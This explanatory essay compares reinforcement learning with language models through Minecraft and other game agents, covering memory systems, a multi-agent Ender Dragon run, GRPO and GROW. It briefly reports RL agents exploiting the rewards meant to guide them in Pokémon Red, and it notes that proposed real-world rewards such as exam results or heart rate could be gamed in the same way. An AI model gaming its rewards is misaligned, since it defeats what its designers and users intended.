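U runs from 1 for the first subtask on the list to 0 for the last. A is 1 if the agent remembers an object useful for the subtask and 0 if it doesn't. N is the distance to that object, from 0 for very close to 1 for far away or unknown. Suppose the list is water, logs, beef, and the agent passes a cow at N = 0.1 before it has found any water or trees. Beef scores 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68 and water scores 0.3, so the agent goes after the cow at once.

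WISE collected all three items in 77% of episodes. MrSteve, an earlier controller that followed the list in order and searched its memory by visual similarity, did so in 33%. When Cheng and Chen replaced WISE's record of objects and their uses with visual matching, its success rate fell to 31%. With labels for the objects but no record of their uses, it reached 56%, so both the labels and the record of uses helped. But these tests used one fixed map, and gathering water, wood and beef requires none of the crafting stages that lead to a diamond.

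### Frontier models using low-level actions

Recent models can also choose low-level actions themselves if they have a good way to remember what has happened. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models the game's images and structured data such as coordinates and inventory. The models used basic commands to move, attack and turn the camera, and could write procedures that combined these commands. The team's memory system, MFM, stored images and outcomes from earlier play in searchable files, and the model added its own notes and plans to them.

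With MFM, GPT-6 Astra mined a diamond from scratch in all three test worlds within 12,000 steps, or about ten minutes of normal play. Without persistent memory, it averaged 6.3 of the task's ten milestones. On the route to the Ender Dragon, with a limit of 36,000 steps, it reached 16 of 24 milestones with MFM and 6.3 without it, but no system killed the dragon.

The diamond result is much better than the success rates of learned agents, but it comes from only three worlds, and the model used a different interface. The model received exact coordinates and could keep its notes after dying. Its thinking time also didn't count toward the step limit.

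Without stored images in its memory, Astra's average on the dragon task fell from 16 milestones to 9.7. In one run, the model recorded a pale animal on a hillside as possible food, then enlarged the saved image and identified it as a wolf. Agents also saved effort by writing procedures. After cutting a staircase by hand, one agent wrote a procedure for cutting a single step and used it 60 times.

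### The Gemini 4 Argon run

After DreamerV3 found diamonds, Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind Video PreTraining, said in Scientific American that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target for AI. Faldor and colleagues placed four agents in a random Minecraft world with killing the dragon as their only objective. The agents were copies of the same general-purpose coding agent, running on Gemini 4 Argon, and each controlled one player by writing programs for Mineflayer.

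The players received a one-paragraph description of the objective and had to divide the work themselves. Their general instructions were to check results, build reusable tools, keep shared notes and report honestly, with no game strategy included. A fifth agent watched for cheating and never played. The agents had a web search tool, but Faldor and colleagues found no sign in the programs or the chat that the agents had used it for the game.

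The team killed the dragon 27 hours and 14 minutes after its first program. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs, exchanged 229 chat messages and died 605 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes across the team. The game kept running while the models generated responses, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. Idle players are easy targets, which may explain some of the deaths.

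Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a division of labour, and another replied with a different plan. The four agents soon settled into roles: collecting food and supplies, mining diamonds, making tools, and preparing the portal to the Nether. In under two hours they had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal.

The next steps took longer. To collect pearls from Endermen, three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. Endermen teleport toward players who look at them, but they are nearly three blocks tall, so they couldn't follow the agents inside. The team had 15 pearls after five and a half hours. Bringing back the blaze powder took more than six hours, partly because one agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions and a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, two agents posted what had caused the loss and a rule for avoiding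 another.

The agents still had to find the stronghold. Because Eyes of Ender fly toward it, two throws from different places give two lines that should cross near it. One agent recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and solved

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the places it threw from, u₁ and u₂ are the directions of flight, and t₁ and t₂ are the unknown distances along each line. On a flat map this gives two equations, one for each coordinate, which is enough to find both distances. The lines crossed 1.3 km from the team's village and 43 m from the portal room.

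On the way there, an agent carrying all twelve eyes drowned. That agent and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the eyes lay and when the game would delete them, and the third agent picked them up two and a half minutes before that deadline. The agents opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

The agents spent the remaining 14 hours or so fighting the dragon in the End, and it killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote rules, such as approaching only while it perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void, a shortcut human players also use. Dying returned them to their beds in the ordinary world, which left the End empty so that it could reset.

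About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals on top of the pillars kept healing the dragon. It also worked out that, without a pickaxe, the agents could stack dirt beside each pillar, climb up and punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later.

The crystals are part of the standard advice for this fight, so Argon very probably had the information from its training. It still took the team more than seven hours in the End to act on it. The agents didn't reliably use the right fact at the right moment.

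Playing until the win cost about $520 at the model's introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard price. The four players used about 1.35 billion input tokens and 16 million output tokens over roughly 24,000 calls. Each call averaged about 56,000 input tokens and 670 output tokens. Input was much larger because a model has to process its context again at each call. The whole session, including the observer and a day of play after the win, cost about $810, or $1,620 at the standard price.

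Faldor and colleagues list six limitations:

- Mineflayer supplied exact information, some of it hidden from human players, and planned routes. Playing from the screen remains much harder.
- On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.
- Argon already knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer, so the run doesn't test whether it could play an unfamiliar game.
- The agents failed often. Besides the 605 deaths, 22% of their programs ended in an error.
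- The game server restarted six times.
- They describe only one run, the first they launched, so they can't say how often the set-up would succeed.

The last point matters because a system that wins only one in 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of winning on its first attempt.

### Two earlier dragon kills

The two hobby projects that relied on more human help were much faster and reported their dragon kills in September 2026, a few weeks before the Argon paper.

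| Agents | What people supplied | Difficulty | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 ready-made tools | Normal | 3 h 56 min | About $93 |
| GPT-6 Astra with Jev | A chosen world, a route and known coordinates | Peaceful | 8 min 43 s | About $1 |
| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | The standard Mineflayer library | Easy | 27 h 14 min | About $520 |

The Claude agent made 388 tool calls and died once, according to Tom's Hardware. It played on a harder setting than the Argon team used, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. There is therefore a strong case that it completed the game autonomously, unless "autonomously" also requires the agent to write its own tools. The Argon run was first only under that stricter definition.

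The fastest run divided the decisions between two models. ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* (2026) describes how its developer, Ronak Malde, used GPT-6 Astra to set goals and Jev to pursue them. Jev quickly picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Mineflayer carried out the movements, and the agent killed the dragon with exploding beds. The run needed only 35 calls to Astra and 131 to Jev. There was little searching to do on the chosen route, and Peaceful mode removes most of the fighting.

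The three projects used different models and settings, so the table can't show how much each kind of help contributed. But ready-made tools probably explain much of the difference between one death and 605, because the Claude agent didn't have to learn through failure how to write a safe program for crossing lava or fighting.

### Separating knowledge from the interface

A language model can do well in a game because it already knows the game or because its interface makes the game easier. Minecraft with Mineflayer provides both advantages, so other games are better for telling their effects apart.

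GPT-6 Astra's run in the online role-playing game World of Warcraft mainly shows how much an interface can help a model, and it is better evidence of programming skill than of an ability to explore. According to the developer's account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, the model cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying, on a private server. Astra received no images. It wrote software that read the server's network messages, took the locations of quests and characters from the server's database, and planned routes with the server's navigation maps. Its training probably included information about the game too, but it hardly needed that information with these files.

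Pokémon shows what a model can do with prior knowledge and an ordinary view of the game. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using a minimal harness based on screenshots, according to Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents. FireRed is a remake of Pokémon Red, and there are many online guides to both. The game also mostly pauses until the player acts, so a slow model loses little by thinking. Astra played through the puzzle game Portal from screenshots in about 24 hours, although it was also given the player's position.

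RL agents have played Pokémon Red without the guides. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained an agent that completed the first part of the game, up to Cerulean City. They found that agents exploited some of the rewards meant to guide them. The same year, David Rubinstein and his collaborators reported that a network of fewer than 10 million parameters had finished the game, after they simplified parts of it and added rewards for progress. Learning from scratch can work even in a game that takes people many hours, if designers supply enough intermediate rewards. Fable 5 didn't need such rewards during play because it could already recognise progress.

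ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small puzzle games that are new to them and come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness. Prior knowledge of a particular game can't explain this improvement, though newer models may have had more practice with games of this kind.

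The harness still made a large difference. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its toolkit, whereas the foundation had measured 30.16% for the same model in July. The two figures may not cover the same games, because the foundation's score comes from a set it doesn't publish. Like the results with MFM, though, they suggest that some failures come from how a system stores and retrieves its experience, not only from the model's reasoning.

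### Which obstacles remain

Agents that write code mostly avoid the wide action space. Su and colleagues' agents had to choose low-level actions, and a strong prior let them do so without years of practice, but they didn't have to act at the speed of the game. Fast, precise control is still a problem for language models, which is why Tang and colleagues used a trained network for it.

Language models have overcome one part of exploration, because they don't need to discover by trial and error that a wooden pickaxe comes before a stone one. They still have to find things in an unfamiliar landscape, although standard Mineflayer tools let them avoid much of that search by revealing hidden blocks. In another experiment by Su and colleagues, new agents had to find and mine a particular ore in a world that an earlier agent had explored. They succeeded in 11 of 12 trials when given all of the earlier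 agent's memory, compared with 1 of 12 when given none. Agents given only the memories from before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than those given none.

Delayed outcomes are less of a problem when the cause appears in a written record. An RL agent has to compare many episodes to find out which action caused a failure, whereas a language model can sometimes work it out from one. After one of Su and colleagues' agents died in lava, it traced the death to a saved procedure that released the sneak key, which keeps a player from walking off an edge, and disabled the procedure. This works only if the model interprets the record correctly. In the Argon run, a program once reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent took two minutes to correct the error. Diagnosis can also be hard when several things are going wrong at once, as the team's long delay in attacking the crystals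 shows.

These systems accept goals in ordinary language, so nobody has to turn each request into a reward. But they remain largely untested on fuzzy goals, because the tasks above all had clear criteria for success, such as killing a dragon or having an item in the inventory. Voyager could judge its own success at tasks it had invented, although GPT-4 did this from text about the agent's state, which is of little use for judging whether a house looks good.

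Language models have overcome the lack of prior knowledge more clearly than the other obstacles, at least in games that people have written about at length. Such knowledge isn't always enough, since early models played NetHack badly despite their knowledge of the game. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models can also work out the rules of games they have never seen, but those games are small puzzles. None of these tests combined unfamiliar rules with as long a chain of steps as Minecraft requires.

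## The comparison with language models

While RL agents were failing to find diamonds, models trained to predict text went from completing sentences to writing working programs. The contrast suggests an argument against RL:

1. Language models improved quickly, and they did so through self-supervised prediction.
2. RL agents in open worlds improved slowly.
3. The learning method explains the difference.
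4. RL is therefore the weaker method.

### How much of the progress came from prediction

Most of the progress in language models from 2018 to 2023 came from training them on prediction. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord attributes much of the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a million-fold increase in pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in a comment quoted by Simon Willison in 2024 that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as powerful. GPT-3 later showed that training a bigger model would improve its performance on many practical tasks.

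Language models' progress after 2023 came from RL as well as pretraining, so it is partly evidence in RL's favour. Ord describes o1, o3 and GPT-5 as pretrained models that OpenAI then trained with large amounts of RL, which brought dramatic improvements in mathematics and software engineering.

Minecraft agents improved slowly, including some that didn't use RL. Before it was trained with RL, Baker and colleagues' cloned policy rarely made even a crafting table, and the Gemma model trained to copy human play never found a diamond. Since imitation alone also did badly in Minecraft, it is hard to attribute the slow progress to RL in particular.

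### Unequal data and computing power

Next-word prediction is a kind of behaviour cloning. For a writer, each word is an action, so the finished text records all of the writer's actions, whereas gameplay video does not record the player's. A model that learns to predict text is therefore copying people's actions in the medium in which it will later act.

Language models have also learned from far more data. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 10^13 tokens. Baker and colleagues' contractors recorded 1,962 hours of Minecraft at 20 actions a second, or about 1.4 × 10^8 actions, which is about 1/70,000 of GPT-4's token count. Even the 70,000 hours of video with inferred actions contain only about 5 × 10^9 actions. A token probably also contains more information on average than a twentieth of a second of Minecraft, because players often just keep holding the same key.

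GPT-4's training also used far more computing power than OpenAI Five's. Ord puts GPT-4 at roughly 10^12 parameters. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, then gives about 700,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 900 times as much as OpenAI Five's main run. The ratio would be lower if only part of GPT-4's network processes each token, but it would probably still be in the hundreds.

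Some of this spending gap exists because language models performed better. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, recall that AI researchers largely abandoned learning from experience because language models could do so many more things. David Silver led the AlphaGo project and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard RL textbook, so neither has a motive to exaggerate what language models can do. If companies moved their money to the method that was giving better results, the spending gap can't fully explain RL's record. More training alone also did little to improve agents in the full version of Craftax.

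### Scoring every step or only the last

Many tests of language models consist of separate questions, and each correct answer adds to the score. An agent looking for a diamond gets no credit for the diamond unless every earlier step succeeds. If each of 12 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all 12 succeed is p¹².

| Success rate per step | Score on 12 separate questions | All 12 steps in a row |
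|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | 89% |

An improvement from 80% to 95% is respectable on an exam, but the same improvement in an agent's success rate on each step makes it almost eight times as likely to complete the whole chain. An agent that improves from 50% to 80% on each step still fails the chain 93% of the time, so years of steady progress could produce almost no visible improvement.

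Dreamer 4 shows how much the scoring method matters. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of episodes, but it usually got as far as a stone pickaxe, so it would score at least 62% on a test that gave equal credit for each of the 12 items on DreamerV3's list.

However, language models have also improved quickly on tests that count only finished tasks. In October 2025, Ord cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. If each step fails with a small probability e, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps, so doubling the length means halving the error rate. Nobody has shown such steady improvement for agents that play Minecraft from the screen. Differences in scoring therefore explain only part of the gap between the two fields.

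### RL on a pretrained model

Developers now combine prediction and RL by training a language model on text first and then applying RL to it. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach widely popular. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first model with openly available parameters to match o1. In a setting known as "zero", DeepSeek applied RL to the pretrained model without first training it on worked examples.

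According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a coding exercise.
2. It writes several answers, each with its reasoning.
3. The program gives answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if the final result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
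4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group, using Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change the policy.

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage, A, of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one is correct, its A is about 2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

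This is the exploration problem from the 20-decision task, and pretraining makes it manageable. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, compared with 0.8% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time. Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* describes the usual approach, in which imitation first raises the success rate above zero and the model then does better learning from its own attempts than from other people's.

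SemiAnalysis also reported, some time after R1, that AI companies were generally spending much less on RL than on pretraining. The gains from RL were therefore large relative to its cost, at least when it started from a model already trained on much of the internet.

### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens them

RL might teach a language model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. To estimate it, they generated n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged

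1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With k = 1, this measures ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds, it measures roughly which problems are within the model's reach at all.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
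|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL almost tripled the model's accuracy but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. The later steps mostly improved performance on the training problems, where single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with other models, and in programming and visual reasoning. On a set of 30 competition problems, a pretrained model solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the original model had missed. A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers also read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the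 pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right.

A small model trained to imitate the written solutions of a stronger model, R1, beat the original at every number of attempts, so in this test imitation, unlike RL, brought in new methods. Yue and colleagues think the model's prior helps RL by making reward reachable, but also restricts it. An answer that departs far from the prior is usually nonsense and earns nothing, so training pushes the model back toward what it already tended to write.

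These results are good evidence about the training methods of early 2025, but they don't establish a general limit on RL. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and training was short by the standards of large companies. When the researchers sampled 32 answers per question instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, and they left open whether much larger runs would overtake the original model. Whether a problem counts as "within reach" also depends on how many attempts are allowed. The researchers used at most about a thousand because, as they point out, even a random typist would solve everything with enough attempts.

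*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model with a curriculum, which means choosing the order of the training tasks. This could plausibly work because a model that never solves a hard problem gets no signal from it, but after mastering easier ones it may solve the hard one occasionally, and GRPO can then improve on that. Milestones helped in the 20-decision task for the same reason. Whether the resulting skill is "new" or a combination of old ones is partly a question of definition.

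The distinction matters less for long tasks than it may seem, because a 12-step chain requires a model to do consistently what it could already do sometimes. If sharpening makes every step reliable, an agent will finish tasks it had practically never finished before.

### GROW: the same kind of RL in Minecraft

*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of RL to a vision-language model that plays Minecraft from the screen with keyboard and mouse actions. Ordinary GRPO treats a complete attempt as one training sample. In a game, an attempt produces hundreds of consecutive images, which soon exceed what the model can process at once. GROW instead splits each attempt into steps. Each sample consists of the latest observation, or a few recent ones, and the action that followed.

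Each step then needs its own reward. If attempt i ends successfully after Hᵢ steps, step t gets

rᵢ,ₜ = γ^(Hᵢ − t)

and every step of a failed attempt gets 0. The algorithm subtracts the average over all steps of all attempts in the group and divides by the standard deviation, as before. Steps near a success therefore get the most credit.

This is a crude way to assign credit. GROW used γ = 0.995 and averaged 248 steps on crafting tasks. If half the attempts in a group succeed and all last 248 steps, the average reward is about 0.29. The first step of a successful attempt also gets about 0.29, so training leaves that action as likely as before, however important it was. The rule also favours shorter solutions, and GROW did become faster. It averaged 128 steps on mining and chopping tasks, compared with 263 for the fastest earlier agent.

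The team began with a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it to imitate 3 million samples of human play. They then trained it with RL on just eight tasks: mining diorite, chopping a birch log, crafting a furnace and an iron pickaxe, cooking pork, smelting gold, and killing a skeleton and a blaze. The RL training took about five days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A program checked whether each attempt had succeeded, and the agent received no rewards for reaching milestones. The team then tested the agent on more than 800 tasks in other worlds.

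| Success rate | Mining and chopping | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight training tasks, before RL | 35.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| Eight training tasks, after RL | 90.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Other tasks, before RL | 41.9% | 21.3% | 19.8% |
| Other tasks, after RL | 59.2% | 68.2% | 47.5% |
| Best earlier agent, all tasks | 50.4% | 39.1% | 39.2% |

The most interesting result is that practice on four crafting and smelting tasks more than tripled the agent's success at hundreds of tasks it had never practised. Earlier RL agents were known for learning one game and nothing else. Many of the unpractised tasks use the same menus as the four practised ones, so the agent may have learned how to operate a furnace or recipe book in general. That would still be a reusable skill, and menus had long been an obstacle for screen-based agents.

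GROW also offers some evidence on whether RL adds abilities. Before RL, the agent never succeeded in tests of breaking obsidian with an iron pickaxe, which requires holding a steady aim for a long time, or of killing a witch that starts out of view. After RL, it succeeded 63.3% and 50.0% of the time. But sharpening could also explain these results, because an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts would usually score zero in a short test, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure pass@256.

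The tasks were also short. Each one started with suitable resources and required a single skill, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has no memory for longer tasks. An agent that succeeded 68% of the time at each of 12 steps would complete all 12 about 1% of the time without retries. GROW is strong evidence that RL can improve a pretrained agent's individual skills in an open world, but it did not test the long chain of skills.

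### Cake, priors and experience

In a 2016 talk, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Predictive learning (now usually called self-supervised learning) was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry on top. His reason was that a reward carries a few bits of feedback at most, whereas predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. Ord later made a similar argument about information. Current practice has roughly the proportions LeCun described, but a method's share of training is a poor guide to its importance, as the gains from RL in Video PreTraining show.

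In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, the researcher Shunyu Yao divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's priors. He argues that for decades researchers concentrated on the algorithm and ignored the priors, when the reverse would have been better. OpenAI tried to turn the digital world into a collection of RL environments. It succeeded at Dota 2 but never came close to building an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and its agents' skills didn't transfer between domains. Yao argues that these agents lacked the knowledge that GPT-2 and GPT-3 later acquired from text.

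Yao doesn't claim that text is enough for games. When he applied RL to GPT-2 in text-based adventure games in 2019, the model took millions of steps to improve at one game and got no better at new ones. He thinks people do better because they can reason before acting, for example by noting that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may hold a weapon. Yao thinks reasoning helps a pretrained model because it has already learned which thoughts tend to be useful. Without that knowledge, adding reasoning to an agent's options should make learning harder. If one of two boxes contains a million dollars, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but adding endless empty boxes reduces that to nothing.

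Much of the evidence supports Yao on priors. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same pretrained model, single-attempt accuracy on the test problems ranged only from 23.8% to 28.1%. But Yao goes too far when he suggests that the algorithm may be the most trivial part. With the same starting policy and training budget, GROW succeeded at 68.4% of crafting and smelting attempts, compared with 43.9% for PPO. Reducing γ from 0.995 to 0.9 cut GROW's rate to 34.9%, probably because an action 50 steps before success then gets only 0.5% of the full reward instead of 78%. Most mathematics problems don't require hundreds of actions in a changing world, so how a method handles delayed rewards may matter more in Minecraft than in the tests Yao has in mind.

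Silver and Sutton agree that earlier RL worked only on closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that human data gave language models their breadth. But they object that the field gave up agents' ability to discover things for themselves. A system trained to imitate people, or to give answers they like, can't easily find a strategy that people would undervalue. AlphaZero, which learned board games without human examples, changed how people play chess and Go. Silver and Sutton expect useful human data to run out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and they want agents to learn continuously from the consequences of their actions over months or years.

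In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton illustrate their case for learning from experience with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The example supports their case, although AlphaProof started from human data and had a program that could check every proof. They also claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurement. They suggest finding rewards in signals such as exam results or heart rate, which agents could exploit in the same way as the rewards in Minecraft. They expect user feedback to correct such mistakes over time, but acknowledge that it offers no guarantee.

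Silver is now testing the strongest form of this view. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes his company as scaling up RL with no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia is an investor, and its announcement contains hopes for the method but no results. Success in a broad, open environment would be the best evidence yet that the need for priors was temporary.

### Which premises survive

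The claims about the pace of progress hold, with two qualifications. Language models did improve much faster than agents in open worlds, but RL contributed to the later gains, and Minecraft agents that learned by imitation also progressed slowly.

The learning method explains only part of the difference between reinforcement learning agents and language models. The best test of this is to keep the task the same and change the training.

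| Task and measure | Prediction or imitation alone | RL from scratch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, Elo rating | 936 | 149 | 1,540 |
| Minecraft with full controls | 0.19 crafting tables an hour | Almost no reward | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes |
| MATH500 mathematics problems | 34.5% correct | – | 74.4% correct |
| Minecraft crafting and smelting tasks outside GROW's RL training | 21.3% success | – | 68.2% success |

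In the two games where researchers tried all three methods, RL from scratch did worst by a wide margin, so the method matters when the agent starts with no knowledge. But prediction had the advantage of learning from existing human records. In every row, adding RL to prediction or imitation greatly improved the results.

The comparison therefore doesn't show that RL is the weaker method. Ord suggests that pretraining gives a model breadth, while RL develops great skill in a narrow area. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari agents would carry knowledge from one game to the next, but training on one usually made it harder to learn another. In Go, where a computer could simulate the rules perfectly and the opponent improved along with the agent, RL from scratch surpassed people without using human knowledge. An agent in Minecraft needs breadth to know what is worth trying, and then enough practice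 to do each step reliably.

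## Fundamental research or focused effort

By 2026 developers could give agents broad knowledge through pretraining and improve their skills through RL, but trained agents playing Minecraft from screen images still rarely obtained a diamond. Some people think engineers could solve this problem with existing methods if a company made it a priority, while others think it requires a discovery that nobody has made.

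### What each position claims

The dispute is easier to judge with a specific target. Suppose the goal is an agent that plays from the screen with keyboard and mouse and obtains a diamond in most hour-long games in new Minecraft worlds. It must also learn an unfamiliar game of similar length without engineers writing rewards or sub-goals. The code-writing agents that killed the Ender Dragon don't meet this target because they used a different interface.

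The "fundamental research" position is that building such an agent requires at least one idea that nobody yet has. The "focused effort" position is that known methods would suffice, given enough data, training environments, computing power and engineering.

Neither position determines how long the work would take, since someone might find a missing idea next year and known methods might need a decade of engineering. Here, "quickly" means within three years, or by October 2029. About that much time passed between the failed MineRL contest of 2019 and the first agent that made a diamond pickaxe.

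It can be hard to tell a new idea from a new combination of old ones. Video PreTraining combined an inverse dynamics model, behaviour cloning and RL, all of which already existed. One workable rule is to count a success as focused effort if a specialist could have described the method beforehand but lacked the means to carry it out.

Experiments can also help decide between the two positions. If a known method keeps improving with more resources, that is evidence for focused effort. If it stops improving well short of the target, that is evidence for fundamental research. The results so far are mixed. In Crafter, a standard algorithm went from about 19% of the maximum reward to about 90% with a thousand times more practice. In the simulated robot tasks, one-step value learning still mostly failed with a billion steps of data.

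### The case for focused effort

The argument runs as follows:

1. Obstacles in games have given way once well-funded teams took them on.
2. Pretrained models now supply the prior knowledge that earlier agents lacked.
3. The main remaining shortage is of varied environments with automatic scoring, which companies can build or buy.
4. A well-funded team could therefore reach the target quickly, without a new idea.

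Minecraft is a good example of what money can achieve. Gizmodo contrasted the failure of the MineRL contestants with OpenAI's success in making diamond tools three years later. Contest entries could train for four days on one graphics processor, while OpenAI's cloning stage alone used 720 processors for nine days, about 1,600 times as much processor time. The OpenAI agent then practised for about 217,000 hours, while the contest allowed only 111.

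Limited resources may also explain some of the slow progress since then. Among the screen-and-keyboard agents compared earlier, OpenAI's 2022 agent still has the highest diamond rate and had by far the most practice in the game. GROW's RL stage, by contrast, ran for five days on one machine. Later teams often wanted their agents to learn from less data or with less help, so their lower success rates don't show that the 2022 method had reached its limit.

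However, Dota 2 and StarCraft II are a biased sample, because people remember the projects that worked. OpenAI also spent years trying to turn the digital world into a collection of RL environments, but this didn't produce an agent that could use a computer. The successful teams made their problems easier too, for example by giving the agents lists of units instead of the screen image.

A well-funded team also hires researchers, who come up with new ideas as well as applying known methods, so success after heavy spending is compatible with either position.

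There is stronger evidence that pretrained models supply prior knowledge. They can recall Minecraft's recipes, identify progress in Pokémon and work out the rules of unfamiliar small puzzle games. But most still can't control a character quickly and precisely, which is half of what the target requires.

Andrej Karpathy expressed a similar confidence in scale in a 2024 comment quoted by Willison. He wrote that after GPT-3, better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity" for progress toward artificial general intelligence, though possibly not forever. He was describing language models, which had a huge supply of text to learn from. A larger computer helps an agent only if the agent has enough worthwhile tasks to practise.

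### Ten thousand years of tasks

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that training across thousands of varied environments will produce RL models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each job. GPT-3 could take on a new job after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The essay argues that RL is still at the earlier stage, in which developers train models on narrow sets of tasks and the models' skills break down elsewhere.

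The essay measures training tasks by how long people would need to do each of them once:

- DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, they would take a person nearly six years of continuous work.
- R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ operations. Matching the pretraining budget of a leading model would take about 6 × 10²⁶, or 1,000 times as many.
- If developers keep the same number of attempts per problem, they therefore need about 6,000 years of tasks. The essay rounds this to the order of 10,000 years.

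For comparison, it estimates that people put about that much work into the operating system Windows Server 2008 or the game *GTA V*. GPT-3's training text would have taken tens of thousands of years to write, but it already existed on the internet.

Barnett and colleagues want to use existing work in the same way, through what they call replication training. The model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write its own version, which passes only if it behaves exactly like the original. This allows automatic scoring of very long tasks, in which the model has to notice and repair its earlier mistakes. However, someone still has to write thorough tests, and programmers rarely have to copy a program exactly.

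Mechanize, the company behind the essay, works on RL environments and would benefit if others accepted the argument. Even so, the essay doubts that replication training would be the last step. It expects this training to produce excellent programmers that still lack people's open-ended abilities and may plan poorly outside software. It therefore predicts a focused effort followed by another "paradigm", which it doesn't describe. The essay is also about writing software, and a model could learn to copy a game's code without learning to play the game.

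A more direct proposal for game-playing agents is to collect all roughly 150,000 games on the online store Steam and add a yes-or-no check to each for whether the agent has beaten it. Its supporters expect a sudden leap like the one after developers applied RL to mathematics.

At ten hours each, Steam's 150,000 games would supply about 171 years of tasks, less than 2% of the 10,000 years that Mechanize calls for. A check at the end of a long game is also a very sparse reward. If an agent finishes a game once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.08% chance of including a success, so GRPO would almost never have anything to learn from. In mathematics, by contrast, pretrained models already succeeded occasionally.

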